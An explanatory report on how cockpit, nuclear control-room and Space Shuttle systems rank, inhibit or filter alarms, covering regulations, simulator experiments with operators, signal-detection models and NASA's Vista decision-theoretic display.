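If a more serious hydraulic failure occurs while an A320 crew is halfway through the checklist for a fuel fault, ECAM replaces the fuel checklist with the hydraulic one and brings back the remaining fuel items when the crew has finished. On the 777, if both faults are cautions, the newer message goes on top regardless of which fault is more serious. When the pilots press the checklist button, they see a list of checklists grouped by alert level and choose where to start.

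The Airbus method saves the crew a decision at a busy moment, but it works only if the manufacturer has ranked the failures correctly. The 1981 FAA study shows why that is hard. The ranking must account for combinations of failures, because losing a generator matters more if another has already failed. When the researchers asked 21 pilots to rank 16 alerts in eight phases of flight, the answers varied widely, although some of that may reflect the different aircraft the pilots flew.

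Ranking can also separate messages that the crew needs to combine. In one example from the study, a ground warning sounds "PULL UP" and a collision warning then sounds "COLLISION – DIVE RIGHT". The correct response is to climb to the right. If the system announced only the ground warning, which is more urgent, it would leave out the turn, and a pilot who obeyed only the collision warning would dive towards the ground.

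### One fault at three points in a take-off

Cockpit systems gradually began to hold back alerts during particular phases of flight. Of the aircraft types in the 1977 FAA study, only the DC-10 held back alerts about system faults, and only below 100 feet in one of its automatic landing modes. By 1981, Concorde and the Airbus A300 had a take-off mode that held back all but a few critical warnings.

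The current generation of the Boeing 737, the 737NG, has neither EICAS nor ECAM, but it inhibits alerts in the same way. One indication blinks when an engine's oil filter is clogged and oil is bypassing it or about to. The engine keeps running on unfiltered oil, so the fault is minor for the next minute. According to CaptainSandL's forum post *inhibits on takeoff roll Boeing 737 NG* (2009), the aircraft suppresses the blinking from 80 knots until it reaches 400 feet or 30 seconds have passed. Boeing's manual would be better evidence for those figures.

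If the filter clogs at 60 knots, when the crew can easily stop, the indication blinks, but at 120 knots it does not. Take-off training slides published by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, include system failures among the reasons to abandon a take-off at low speed. At high speed, the slides list only an engine failure or fire and an aircraft that is unsafe or unable to fly, so a clogged filter is not a reason to stop. At 2,000 feet the inhibition has ended and the indication can blink again, when one pilot can fly while the other reads a checklist. The post does not specify whether a steady light stays on while the blinking is inhibited.

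The delay is short. If the aircraft gains 4 knots every second, lifts off at 148 knots and then climbs at 40 feet per second, it takes 7 seconds to go from 120 knots to lift-off and another 10 to reach 400 feet. The crew would therefore learn of the filter about 17 seconds late.

A distraction at the same moment can do far more harm because of *decision speed*, or V1. A crew that has not begun to stop by V1 may not be able to stop before the runway ends. Suppose V1 is 140 knots, the runway is 2,200 metres long and the brakes slow the aircraft by 3 metres per second every second. The aircraft uses about 1,260 metres to reach 140 knots and 865 metres to stop, which leaves 75 metres. If the captain sees an amber message at 140 knots and takes two seconds to work out what it means before braking, the aircraft reaches 148 knots and needs about 2,375 metres. It runs off the end of the runway at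 more than 60 knots. A crew that stopped from 60 knots would have used less than 400 metres of runway in all.

In this example, carrying on with a clogged filter would have been much safer than stopping. salamanderpress (2009), whose question *inhibits on takeoff roll Boeing 737 NG* prompted CaptainSandL's reply, suggests that these inhibits may be meant to prevent needless high-speed stops. The same post quotes the 737NG manual on windshear, a sudden change in wind that can reduce an aircraft's lift. The system that looks for windshear ahead holds back new cautions between 80 knots and 400 feet, but it holds back new warnings, which are more serious, for a shorter period, between 100 knots and 50 feet.

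Inhibiting alerts cannot prevent every harmful distraction, because some alerts are too important to suppress. In 1992, a false stall warning just after an L-1011 took off from New York led the crew to land again without enough runway left to stop. Fire destroyed the aircraft, but everyone escaped.

Many pilots in the 1981 FAA study wanted to inhibit all but the most serious messages during the last part of take-off and the final approach. But 90% preferred to hold back only one part of an alert, for example by silencing a fire bell while leaving the main warning light on. The Boeing 757 fire alert described earlier works the same way, showing a text message but delaying the bell.

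### What rule 25.1322 requires

The US rule on cockpit alerts, 14 CFR 25.1322, took its present form in January 2011, when the FAA revised it to match new European requirements. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consideration for Alerting* (2013) sets out parts of the rule beside the FAA's advisory circular, which describes acceptable ways to comply. Besides the three ranks and the ban on unnecessary alerts described earlier, the rule requires that crews be able to detect and understand alerts in all foreseeable conditions, including when several arrive together. Advisories may be any colour except red or green, and the rule limits the use of red, amber and yellow for anything other than warnings and cautions. An alert must disappear once the condition that caused it has ended.

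The circular turns the dark cockpit into a general instruction that a condition the crew does not need to know about should not produce an alert. If there are more messages than the screen can hold, it recommends showing how many are waiting and how urgent they are. It largely leaves the manufacturer to decide which conditions need an alert, since that depends on the aircraft's systems and cockpit philosophy. It also recommends inhibiting an alert when it could itself create a hazard, as described earlier.

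When EASA, Europe's regulator, consulted on its version of the rule, 14 organisations sent 136 comments. According to EASA's *Comment Response Document (CRD) to Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2009-12* (2011), Airbus welcomed the new standards but objected strongly to the limits on colour. It used yellow for ordinary information, such as a temporary flight path, and flashing green for readings that were approaching a limit. More than 5,000 Airbus aircraft were already in service, and Airbus argued that a different colour scheme on new models would confuse pilots who moved between old and new ones. It saw no evidence that its existing colours had caused confusion.

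EASA rejected the change. It replied that yellow and amber look too similar, that crews who see yellow all day may stop treating it as a sign of trouble, and that green should always mean normal. It did allow limited use of yellow for other purposes. Another commenter asked it to ban amber for advisories, but EASA declined because it had already approved such designs and they had an acceptable safety record. Airbus had the better case on the drawbacks of changing a familiar cockpit, but a dark cockpit depends on EASA's argument, because a colour attracts attention only if it is rare.

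Bombardier objected to a requirement that warnings and cautions reach the crew through at least two senses. It pointed out that the draft guidance accepted a single signal in some cases, such as a flag on the main flight display showing that an instrument had failed. EASA tightened the guidance to match the requirement, reasoning that a busy crew about to land might not immediately notice the flag.

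The rule also covers faulty alerts. If a horn sounds continuously because its circuit has failed, the pilots must have a way to silence it, but not one so easy to reach that they might use it by accident or reflex. A clear sign must show that they have silenced it. Airbus found the draft wording ambiguous, and EASA explained that, depending on the design, a pilot might silence one sound or all of them. The sign matters because silencing them all leaves the cockpit without audible alerts for the rest of the flight.

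### What silence can mean

The case for the dark cockpit starts from the limited attention of two pilots. With no flight engineer, every message competes with flying the aircraft, and withholding a minor one for 17 seconds does almost no harm. The best experimental evidence in the 1981 FAA study comes from the manufacturer Douglas, where 12 pilots each flew 12 simulated flights. They corrected faults faster and made fewer errors when the system ranked the alerts, and also when it inhibited some of them. However, the researchers had told the pilots that several failures might occur together. The test therefore shows that ranking helps pilots who expect trouble, but it is weaker evidence on whether a crew will notice a missing alert on an ordinary day.

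A dark panel is more likely to hide a fault when a single cause can disable both a system and its alert, for instance when the system and its sensor share an electrical supply. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in 10,000 and its alert is out of order on one flight in 1,000. If these failures are independent, the panel hides the fault on only one flight in ten million, and designers can argue that a dark panel is almost always right. If one fault in ten also disables its own alert, the panel hides the fault on about one flight in 100,000, a hundred times as often.

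A dark panel looks the same to a pilot whether the system is normal, the aircraft is inhibiting an alert or the sensor has failed. The A320 shows a "T.O. INHIBIT" memo during take-off, but the memo appears whether or not an alert is waiting, so it removes only part of the uncertainty. CaptainSandL writes that the 737NG has no "INHIBIT" feature, so its pilots have to remember which alerts are unavailable and when.

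Some silences are unintentional. The 1977 FAA study gives the example of the ground proximity warning, which used a radio signal to measure height above the ground. Above 2,500 or 5,000 feet, depending on the equipment, the signal was invalid and the warning could not sound. This was usually harmless because the ground was far away, but pilots would hear the same silence if the height sensor failed near the ground and nothing reported the failure.

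US guidance on cockpit displays partly addresses this by calling for an alert when the information on a display is no longer reliable enough. Alerts that have already appeared are harder to handle. Airbus asked EASA to allow exceptions to the requirement that alerts disappear when the fault ends, including when the data needed to detect the fault are unavailable. EASA refused, because an alert that remains after a fault has ended misleads the crew. But losing the data does not end the fault, and if a message disappears because its sensor has stopped working, the pilots may conclude that the problem has gone away.

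## Simulator tests of filtered nuclear alarms

In the Douglas cockpit tests of 1981, pilots corrected faults faster when the system ranked or inhibited alerts. Tests of nuclear operators gave less clear results. Developers often judged a filter by counting alarms rather than measuring operators' performance. *Practical alarm filtering*, an article on software from the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory, describes the filter as successful in a chemical plant and cites a 90% cut in alarm messages.

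### Early tests, 1982 to 1992

Marshall (1982) tested HALO, the Norwegian system described earlier, on students who had never run a plant. They had to identify disturbances in a simulated reactor from still displays, which showed an unfiltered list of alarms, a filtered list, or a filtered list with an overview of the plant. According to a 2000 U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission study that reviews the early research, filtering made the diagnoses more accurate for some disturbances but no faster. Still displays remove much of the difficulty of an alarm flood, in which new alarms keep arriving while the operator reads the old ones.

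Baker and colleagues (1985) gave HALO a harder test, in which seven two-person crews dealt with 12 simulated events as they unfolded. The filter removed about half of the alarms but had little effect on performance. Crews detected 81% of events early in a scenario but only 51% of late ones, and filtering did not prevent the drop. The systems also differed in how they displayed alarms, so the test could not isolate the effect of the filter.

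Halving the alarms may not have been enough. Louisiana State University tested students on a pipeline simulator at five alarm rates. According to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, the students responded as quickly at ten alarms in ten minutes as at one, and slowed down measurably only at 20. If that pattern holds, cutting alarms from 20 to ten would help, but not from ten to five. Cutting them from 200 to 100 might not help either, if both are more than anyone can read. In the transformer failure described earlier, removing three-quarters of the 1,364 events would still have left an event about every two seconds.

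Fujita (1988, 1989) compared Mitsubishi's system, which ranked alarms by colour without hiding them, with a system that lacked these features, using nine crews of three experienced operators. With Mitsubishi's system, crews identified the first fault no sooner, but they detected a second fault sooner in three of four scenarios and took action sooner in two of four. Fujita concluded that the ranking made operators less likely to fixate on the first fault. In a separate test, Fujita and Sanquist (1988) asked three operators to think aloud while they handled simulated faults. The operators liked the alarm filter but performed no better with it.

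EPRI's 1992 test used 15 licensed operators and a simulator of the alarm system alone. One version of the alarm screen suppressed the alarms that normally follow a reactor and turbine trip. Operators using it missed half as many unusual alarms as they did with ordinary alarm tiles. But one operator objected that the timing of some normal alarms helps a crew understand what is happening. For example, if an alarm that usually comes ten seconds after a trip takes 40 seconds, the delay may point to a fault. A filter that hides the alarm also hides the delay. EPRI later recommended highlighting unusual alarms and leaving the others in place, which avoids this problem.

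### Six crews from Loviisa

Most of these tests compared whole alarm systems, so a good display could make up for a poor filter, or the reverse. In the 2000 study, researchers from Brookhaven National Laboratory, the Halden project and the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission varied the features separately. The volunteers were twelve operators from Finland's Loviisa nuclear plant, with about ten years of control-room experience on average. They worked in pairs, one responsible for the reactor and the other for the turbine. The Halden simulator modeled their own type of plant, but its controls were new to most of them, so they trained for eight hours at Loviisa and at least two days at Halden.

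The researchers compared three levels of filtering. The first showed every alarm. Moderate filtering picked out nuisance alarms, including momentary ones, and cut the number of alarms by about 50%. Maximum filtering also picked out redundant alarms, and cut the number by about 75% in total.

The system then either suppressed the alarms it had picked out or showed them silently in a separate low-priority list that was always visible. The researchers called the second method "dynamic prioritization". They also tried three displays. The first showed about 1,400 alarms as tiles across eight screens. The second combined a small set of important tiles with message lists, and the third combined message lists with alarms built into plant diagrams.

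Testing every combination would have cost too much, so the researchers chose eight. Each crew used each combination in one simple scenario and one complex one, for 16 runs per crew and 96 in all. Simple scenarios included a turbine trip, while complex ones included a ruptured steam generator tube, oil in the compressed-air system, and the loss of the main transformer in heavy snow. Each run lasted 30 to 45 minutes. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour one alarm system.

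The researchers measured performance in several ways. A plant index compared readings such as pressure and water level with the values ideal handling would have produced. For a task score, an operations expert watched each run and ticked off the things a good crew should notice or do, weighted by importance. If the first stage of a two-stage scenario was worth three times as much as the second, a crew that completed 80% of the first and all of the second would score 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 100 = 85.

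To measure situation awareness, the researchers stopped each scenario three times and blanked the screens. They asked the operators what had just happened, what state the plant was in and what would happen next. The operators also rated their workload during these breaks.

### What operators preferred and how they performed

Every crew detected the disturbances and handled them effectively. The plant index did not differ significantly between the alarm systems. The task scores varied more, but not in the way advocates of filtering would expect. This table gives scores for the display that combined tiles with lists, along with the number of operators who ranked each level of filtering first. The scores are averages of the means the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission published for each combination.

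| Filtering | Alarms remaining | Simple scenarios | Complex scenarios | Overall score | Operators' first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76.2 | 80.5 | 78.3 | 0 of 12 |
| Moderate | About 50% | 72.5 | 63.5 | 68.0 | 2 of 12 |
| Maximum | About 25% | 81.2 | 71.6 | 76.4 | 10 of 12 |

All 12 operators ranked the unfiltered system last, but crews scored as well with it as with maximum filtering, and scored worst with moderate filtering. The researchers called this result puzzling because they had expected each step of filtering to help. With the full set of tiles, crews scored about 79 on average whether or not the system suppressed nuisance alarms.

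The operators had sensible reasons for preferring maximum filtering. They said it made important alarms easier to find, and they named no important alarm that the rules had removed in any of the 16 scenarios. This evidence is stronger because the low-priority list had let them see what the rules picked out. But it covers only 16 scenarios, and several operators still worried that maximum filtering might hide something they needed. One said he preferred it only on the assumption that the logic was completely correct. Several mainly noticed the benefit after a disturbance was over, too late for it to help them respond.

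The most troubling result was that, with suppression, the average situation awareness score fell from 0.71 early in a scenario to 0.57 late in it. With the separate low-priority list, it rose from 0.62 to 0.70. The operators' comments suggest a reason. Early in a disturbance they mainly wanted to know which alarms were active and where, but later they used the order of the alarms to work out how the event had developed. Suppression removes some alarms from that sequence, and the operator in EPRI's 1992 test raised a similar objection.

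The researchers were less concerned because no other measure showed that suppression had caused difficulty. They inferred that operators had still been aware of the critical information. That may be right, but the other measures had barely responded to any change in the alarm system, so they might not have detected a difficulty.

The results for workload were also mixed. Operators rated their workload lower with suppression than with the separate list under moderate filtering (37 versus 39), but higher under maximum filtering (41 versus 37). Perhaps operators had to work harder to follow events when the system hid most of the alarms.

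Any of these differences could be due to chance. The researchers counted a result as significant if it would arise by chance less than 10% of the time, a looser standard than the usual 5%. They also ran 126 analyses, comparing the alarm systems in seven ways on each of 18 measures. Even if the alarm systems had made no difference and each analysis had tested only one effect, about 13 would have appeared significant. The awareness result passed a stricter 1% test, but chance could easily produce one result that strong in 126 analyses. The researchers recognised the problem and gave more weight to results that other measures supported.

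### Too few crews, or a change of strategy

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's researchers considered whether a mix-up between features, unsuitable scenarios or poor measures had hidden real differences between the alarm systems, and rejected all three explanations. They concluded that the systems had made little difference because all of them were well designed and the operators could get information elsewhere. When a message list filled up, many operators switched to the tiles. One stopped using the alarms as soon as he recognised the disturbance and turned to the plant diagrams, and a filter can't much help operators who do this before the alarm flood arrives.

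A trial in the process industry makes this plausible. In that trial, reported in Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays*, a display's effectiveness depended partly on the strategy operators used to respond to alarms.

Six crews may have been too few to detect a difference, a simpler explanation that the researchers did not discuss. Task scores in a typical condition had a standard deviation of about 16 points. Suppose each crew does two runs with one alarm system and two with another, and all the scores vary independently. The average difference over six crews then has a standard error of 16/√6, or about 6.5 points, so it must reach about 13 points to be significant at the 10% level. If an alarm system truly raised scores by 8 points, the measured difference would usually fall short of that. Detecting the improvement four times out of five would have taken between 25 and 30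 crews.

This estimate is somewhat pessimistic, because comparing each crew with itself removes some of the variation. The researchers did find a significant 8-point difference between moderate and maximum filtering after pooling four runs per crew at each level. But the experiment could still miss large effects. In complex scenarios with maximum filtering, crews averaged 80 with suppression and 63 with the separate list, yet the researchers reported no significant difference in task scores between the two methods.

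The study tested too few crews to rule out either a useful benefit or a harmful effect from filtering. The small sample is not evidence that filtering helped. The unfiltered system had the highest average in the table, and testing more crews might have confirmed that result.

The change of strategy is also possible, but the experiment could not test it because crews always had the other displays. The researchers proposed adding runs with no alarm system and runs with only the alarm system. They also suggested repeating part of the study in a conventional control room, where operators have fewer other sources of information. If their explanation is right, filtering should make more difference there.

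### Why operators wanted a list they could open

Ten of the 12 operators preferred suppression to the separate low-priority list. They acknowledged that the list made everything immediately available and was handy for checking equipment status. But it seldom contained anything useful, and they worried that it would distract them or that somebody in a hurry would read the wrong list. Splitting alarms between lists also made it harder to see the order in which they occurred. With suppression, operators could open the extra list when they had a question and ignore it otherwise.

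The study did not include elimination. Operators opposed it partly because they use many routine alarms after a reactor trip to confirm that equipment has responded correctly. They can learn something from an alarm's absence only if they would have seen the alarm had it occurred. Mitsubishi's researchers had found a similar preference in 1987, when operators asked to keep status alarms on display.

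The operators were reluctant to scroll through a message list to reach alarms on another page, and most gave up scrolling when the workload was high. Opening a list of suppressed alarms takes the same kind of effort, so this behavior weakens the case for suppression.

The vote also compared suppression with only one form of prioritisation, the separate list. It left out ranking by colour, which had helped Fujita's crews detect second faults sooner.

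Eight of the 12 operators most liked the display that combined a few important tiles with message lists, and six ranked the full set of tiles last. One operator began the study thinking that tiles were old-fashioned and ended it wanting the key alarms on them. In simple scenarios, though, crews scored 88 with the full set of tiles and 75 with the combination. In complex scenarios, they scored 70 with the full set and 73 with the combination.

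The operators also opposed letting crews change the level of filtering during an event. If somebody switched to maximum filtering, a colleague might assume that the system was showing every alarm and misread a short list as good news.

### Later guidance and experiments

Brown, O'Hara and Higgins (2000) drew partly on this experiment when they revised the US regulator's guidance on alarm systems in *Advanced Alarm Systems*. An earlier paper on the experiment, *An experimental investigation of the effects of alarm processing and display*, treats the absence of deficient performance in any condition as support for many of the guidelines. But crews also coped in the two of the eight conditions that had no filtering.

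Under one guideline, alarm processing should reduce the number of alarms during abnormal conditions. The support for this guideline came from the operators' comments. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledged that neither this study nor earlier ones showed how much reduction was needed to improve performance.

The NRC also reports observations of crews using a new alarm system, computer-based procedures and graphic displays of the plant in full-scale training simulations. The crews accepted the new equipment, had less work to do, and changed how they divided tasks and communicated. Because all three systems were introduced together, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the alarm system.

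Some later experiments were narrower and concerned the information an alarm gives the operator. In *A study on trust in alarms in a nuclear power plant*, undergraduates diagnosing faults in a simplified plant simulation performed better with three-state alarms than with two-state alarms, and trusted the three-state alarms more. Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues (2012) examined the same two types in *Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator*. These experiments provide little evidence about how experienced crews cope when a filter hides alarms.

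EPRI has since developed and tested further methods of prioritising and filtering alarms, to reduce the risk that overloaded operators miss important ones or notice them late. Its brief description of the project includes no results for operator performance, so it does not show whether the newer methods work better than those at Halden.

A larger experiment would be difficult to run. The NRC notes that controlled tests with real operators and full scenarios are hard because crews can succeed in many different ways. This variety is part of why small samples are unreliable. With the Halden design, 25 crews would need 400 runs of up to 45 minutes each, after at least two days of simulator training per crew.

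## Calculating which information is worth showing

The Halden experiment did not establish how many alarms a filter should remove. Engineers usually decide which to remove by judgement, one alarm at a time. Since the 1980s, some researchers have tried to calculate the answer from how much a signal improves what the operator does.

### The alarm and the operator as one detector

Engineers normally set an alarm limit for the best balance between detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods (1985) showed in *Systems with Human Monitors* that this limit is not the best one when a person has to respond to the alarm. They modelled the machine and the operator as a two-stage detector. The machine monitors noisy data and raises an alarm when the evidence crosses its limit. The operator then looks at other data, which may partly repeat the machine's, and decides whether the alarm is real.

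In the earlier example, a pump's gauge reads around 100 when the pump is healthy and around 85 when it is faulty. If 100 of every 10,000 readings come from a faulty pump, and the engineer considers one missed fault as bad as 400 false alarms, a limit of 95 is much better for the machine alone than a limit of 90, because it misses 2 faults instead of 16.

The example can also include an operator, who answers each alarm by checking a second, independent gauge. On this gauge, healthy and faulty pumps differ by two standard deviations. The operator acts only if a fault then seems more likely than not.

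| | Limit of 95 | Limit of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 1,668 | 309 |
| Real faults among them | 98 | 84 |
| Evidence the operator needs from the second gauge | 16 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| Faults the operator acts on | 34 | 58 |
| Healthy pumps the operator acts on | 13 | 15 |

The more sensitive alarm catches 14 more faults, but the operator and alarm together catch 24 fewer. With 16 false alarms for every real one, the operator reasonably demands strong evidence before believing an alarm, and most faulty pumps don't produce evidence that strong. An operator willing to act on a one-in-20 chance of a fault would catch about the same number of faults with either limit (84 and 82), but would respond needlessly 282 times with the sensitive alarm and 111 times with the other.

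Sorkin and Woods also linked the effect to workload, since a busy operator checks alarms differently from an idle one. They concluded that designers could greatly improve the joint performance of operator and machine by setting the machine's limit to suit the operator's workload. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods added that an operator should treat the machine's output as evidence rather than a verdict to accept or reject. The output's value as evidence falls quickly if the machine is biased towards or against reporting events, even if it is a sensitive detector.

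Two experiments complicate this advice. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots steer a cursor while a traffic display warned them of possible collisions. The alert was right about 75% of the time in both experiments, but over 80 aircraft it made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in the first, and 4 misses and 16 false alarms in the second. Pilots complied less with the second alert, which fits the two-stage model. But they judged conflicts more accurately and steered better with it, perhaps because pilots can ignore the traffic display when an alert that rarely misses is silent.

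Even the second alert was real 42 times out of 58 (72%), compared with 6% for the pump alarm set at 95, so the result provides little evidence about alarms that are nearly always false. The benefit for steering is also uncertain. *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations* (Colcombe, 2006), a dissertation covering four experiments with a similar display, reports that higher false-alarm rates made pilots worse at the tasks they were doing at the same time.

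An alarm could also tell the operator how likely a fault is, rather than give a yes-or-no signal based on a single limit. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) found that such graded alarms could help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to their workload. According to Wickens and Colcombe, the benefit in that study appeared when the other task was hard. In their own first experiment, a graded alert sped up responses when steering was easy but slowed them when it was hard, and was no better overall than a yes-or-no alert.

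Real operators also do things that the model leaves out. *The Complexity of Signal Detection* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2008) examined air traffic controllers who acted independently of an alert, or who saw the alert and waited for more information, neither accepting nor rejecting it.

### Vista and the Space Shuttle's engines

The two-stage model helps an engineer set one alarm, but it does not help decide which pressures, temperatures and valve positions to show an operator on a screen. NASA and the aerospace company Rockwell took up that problem in 1991 with the Vista project, for the Houston flight controllers who monitored the Space Shuttle's propulsion.

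The Shuttle fired two large manoeuvring engines to enter and change orbit. Horvitz and Barry (1995), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, describe the choice a controller faced if something went wrong during such a burn. Continuing could destroy the engine or the whole Shuttle, while stopping too early could force the crew to ditch in the ocean. An expert's estimates of the risk of engine damage and flying shrapnel changed over just five seconds of continued burning. Meanwhile, the controller had to read a crowded screen and call up others to see trends.

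Vista was based on a *belief network*, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. In the network for a manoeuvring engine, the pressure in the helium tank affects the readings of two gauges, but each gauge can also fail. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a leak is 1% and that each gauge independently has a 2% chance of showing the wrong state. If the first gauge reads low, the probability of a leak rises to 33%. If the second gauge then reads normal, the probability falls back to 1%, but if it also reads low, the probability rises to 96%. The network made these calculations for all its faults and sensors together, and repeated them as new data arrived from the Shuttle.

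The first prototype used these probabilities to rearrange the screen. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to the Display of Information for Time-Critical Decisions* (Horvitz, Ruokangas and colleagues, 1992) explains that each engine system had a panel in a fixed position, which expanded to show more detail when the probability that the system was normal dropped below a threshold. The prototype also listed possible faults twice, once by likelihood and once by likelihood multiplied by the loss from delay. For example, a fault with a 60% probability and a loss of 1 unit per second of delay scores 0.6. A fault with a 10% probability and a loss of 20 units per second scores 2 and goes to the top of the second list.

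Vista-II, the version for live operations, also ranked the actions a controller could take. Barry, Horvitz and colleagues list four in *Vista Goes Online*: continue the burn, stop it, or switch to one of two backup configurations. Controllers could override the automatic choice of display from a menu. They could also set a probability above which the program stopped updating its diagnosis, because some faults look convincing at first and then begin to resemble something else. This setting would also preserve a wrong first diagnosis.

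Vista-II went into service at Mission Control in 1993, and its choice of what to display still depended on human judgement. Barry and colleagues surveyed the flight controllers to get the starting probabilities and the values of different outcomes, and they describe the values as reflecting experienced controllers' "gut feeling". The controllers had to judge how likely each fault was and how bad each mistake would be, but they no longer had to judge in advance which reading would matter in each situation.

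### Putting a value on a reading

A panel that expands when a fault becomes likely responds to the state of the engine, regardless of whether the extra detail would change what the controller does. Horvitz and Barry proposed a measure that accounts for this, the *expected value of revealed information* (EVRI).

The computer already has every reading, so it doesn't need to guess what a hidden gauge would show. It works out what an expert would do with the readings now on display, and what the same expert would do with some more. It then compares the two choices using all the data. The calculation needs these symbols:

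- Hⱼ is one possible state of the engine, such as "helium leak", and Σⱼ means adding up over all the states.
- A is an action, and u(A, Hⱼ) is its utility, a number for how good the result is if the engine is in state Hⱼ.
- D is the set of readings on display, e is the set the computer might add, and C is the complete set.
- p(Hⱼ | D) is the probability of state Hⱼ given the readings in D and the background knowledge in the model.

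The expert's choice, best(D), is the action with the highest expected utility on the displayed readings, Σⱼ p(Hⱼ | D) u(A, Hⱼ). Its value in the light of everything the computer has is:

V(D) = Σⱼ p(Hⱼ | C) u(best(D), Hⱼ)

The value of revealing the extra readings is the improvement:

EVRI = V(D + e) − V(D)

In the helium example, suppose that continuing the burn is worth 100 without a leak and 0 with one, and that stopping is worth 70 either way. The display shows only the first gauge, which reads low. The expert estimates a 33% chance of a leak, which gives continuing an expected value of 67, and so decides to stop. The computer also has the reading from the hidden second gauge, which is normal. It calculates a 1% chance of a leak, which gives continuing an expected value of 99. Revealing the second gauge would change the expert's decision from stopping to continuing, so its EVRI is 99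 − 70 = 29.

If the second gauge had also read low, the expert would have stopped with or without it, so its EVRI would be zero. The formula assigns no value to information that only confirms a correct decision, although nuclear operators valued routine alarms for that confirmation.

Reading takes time, so Horvitz and Barry also defined a net version in which utility depends on delay, written u(A, Hⱼ, t). V(D) then uses u(best(D), Hⱼ, t(D)), where t(D) is the time needed to read the displayed data. The delay can affect which action is best. An extra reading is now worth showing only if it raises the utility of the decision by more than the added reading time lowers it.

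EVRI assumes that the operator reasons as well as the model. For less experienced people, Horvitz and Barry replaced the expert's choice with a prediction of what the operator will actually do. This gives the *expected value of displayed information*, or EVDI:

W(D) = Σᵢ p(Aᵢ | D) Σⱼ p(Hⱼ | C) u(Aᵢ, Hⱼ, t(D))

EVDI = W(D + e) − W(D)

Here p(Aᵢ | D) is the probability that this operator takes action Aᵢ after seeing D, and Σᵢ sums over the possible actions. An operator confused by a busy screen is less likely to take the right action, so extra data can have a negative EVDI even when reading them takes no time.

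### When three seconds cost too much

Suppose a second gauge raises an operator's chance of taking the right action from 0.80 to 0.86. The right action is worth 100 units and the wrong one is worth nothing, so the gauge adds 6 units on average. Reading it takes 3 seconds. If each second of delay reduces the value by 1 unit, showing the gauge gains 3 units overall, but at 3 units a second it loses 3. The gauge is worth showing as long as each second of delay loses less than 2 units.

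A trainee might get more from the same gauge. If reading it takes 8 seconds but raises the trainee's chance of being right from 0.50 to 0.75, showing it gains 17 units at the lower penalty for delay and 1 unit at the higher. A display built on these numbers would show the trainee a gauge that it hides from the expert in the same emergency.

A system can also highlight information instead of hiding it, which is called prioritisation when applied to alarms. If colour draws the expert's eye to the gauge and cuts the reading time to 1 second, showing the gauge gains 3 units even at 3 units a second. Horvitz and Barry called highlighting a more conservative use of their measures because it keeps all the data on the screen.

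A full calculation would compare every possible combination of readings, and 30 readings have more than a billion combinations. Horvitz and Barry therefore suggested choosing among ready-made groups or testing one reading at a time. Testing one at a time is fast but can miss readings that are useful only as a pair. If it takes two low pressure readings to justify stopping a burn, each gauge scores zero when tested alone.

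Predicting the operator's actions is harder still. Vista's team asked expert trainers to build belief networks that matched trainees' understanding of the engines. The trainers found it easiest to start from the expert network and delete the distinctions a trainee would miss. To predict actions from these beliefs, the team tried assuming that operators choose the action they believe is best, and also tried the weaker assumption that operators are only more likely to choose better actions. Horvitz and Barry considered EVRI more suitable for Mission Control, because experts made the live decisions there, and EVDI more promising for training.

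### Enthusiasm without measurements

Vista-II, the system in daily use, was simpler than the formulas and chose its displays with thresholds and predefined levels of detail. By 1995, Horvitz and Barry had put EVRI into a prototype of its successor, Vista-III, to colour critical readings, and they expected NASA to certify Vista-III for flight operations within a year.

There is little reported evidence on how well Vista performed. Horvitz and colleagues write that NASA's propulsion team reviewed the first prototype enthusiastically. Barry and colleagues write that Vista-II's probabilities and utilities worked extremely well in rigorous tests, but they give no figures. Horvitz and Barry report that experts and trainees liked the evolving system. None of these accounts compares controllers' decisions with and without Vista. The Halden operators also liked filtering that did not raise their scores,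 so the controllers' enthusiasm is weak evidence that Vista improved their decisions.

More recent work gives a reason to measure how people actually use information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of a signal by how much it could reduce losses if somebody used it optimally, but notes that people may misread it or give it the wrong weight. In an experiment described in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), an AI system's predictions held about 65% of the available information value. People deciding alone achieved about 15%, and people who could see the predictions achieved only 30%. An EVRI calculation would have assumed they used the predictions perfectly.

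*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) distinguishes readers who take the displayed facts at face value from readers who also draw conclusions from what the algorithm left out. EVRI assumes the first kind of reader. But a controller who knows that Vista expands a panel when something is wrong learns a good deal from the expansion itself, and may take an unexpanded panel as a sign that nothing is wrong. Guo and Spiess prove that a display designed for readers who make such inferences can serve other readers arbitrarily badly, and recommend designing for readers who don't make them.

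They also tested the idea on data from about 1,500 homes. An algorithm that chose up to ten characteristics for each home cut the error by more than half compared with always showing the same ones. It also did better than showing all 43 characteristics other than the price. The readers were mathematical models, not people, and the algorithm had access to the price, so it could leave out true facts that would mislead them.

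### When the model is wrong

A computer using EVRI can hide accurate information for the same reason. Suppose neither helium gauge is on display, the first reads low and the second reads normal. The computer calculates a 1% chance of a leak. Showing only the first gauge would lead the expert to stop a burn that should probably continue, so that gauge has an EVRI of minus 29 and the computer keeps it hidden.

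If the leak is real and the second gauge is stuck, the computer has hidden the only gauge that was right. This would be rare if the second gauge failed as seldom as assumed in the model. But if that type of gauge often sticks at normal, the display will repeatedly leave out the evidence that the model is wrong. Showing both gauges would at least let the expert see that they disagree.

Vista's engineers modelled many kinds of sensor failure in the network. Horvitz and Barry also acknowledged that their models could be incomplete or inaccurate. In 1995 they were still looking for ways for the system to estimate how reliable its diagnosis was and to identify when a person was likely to understand the problem better.

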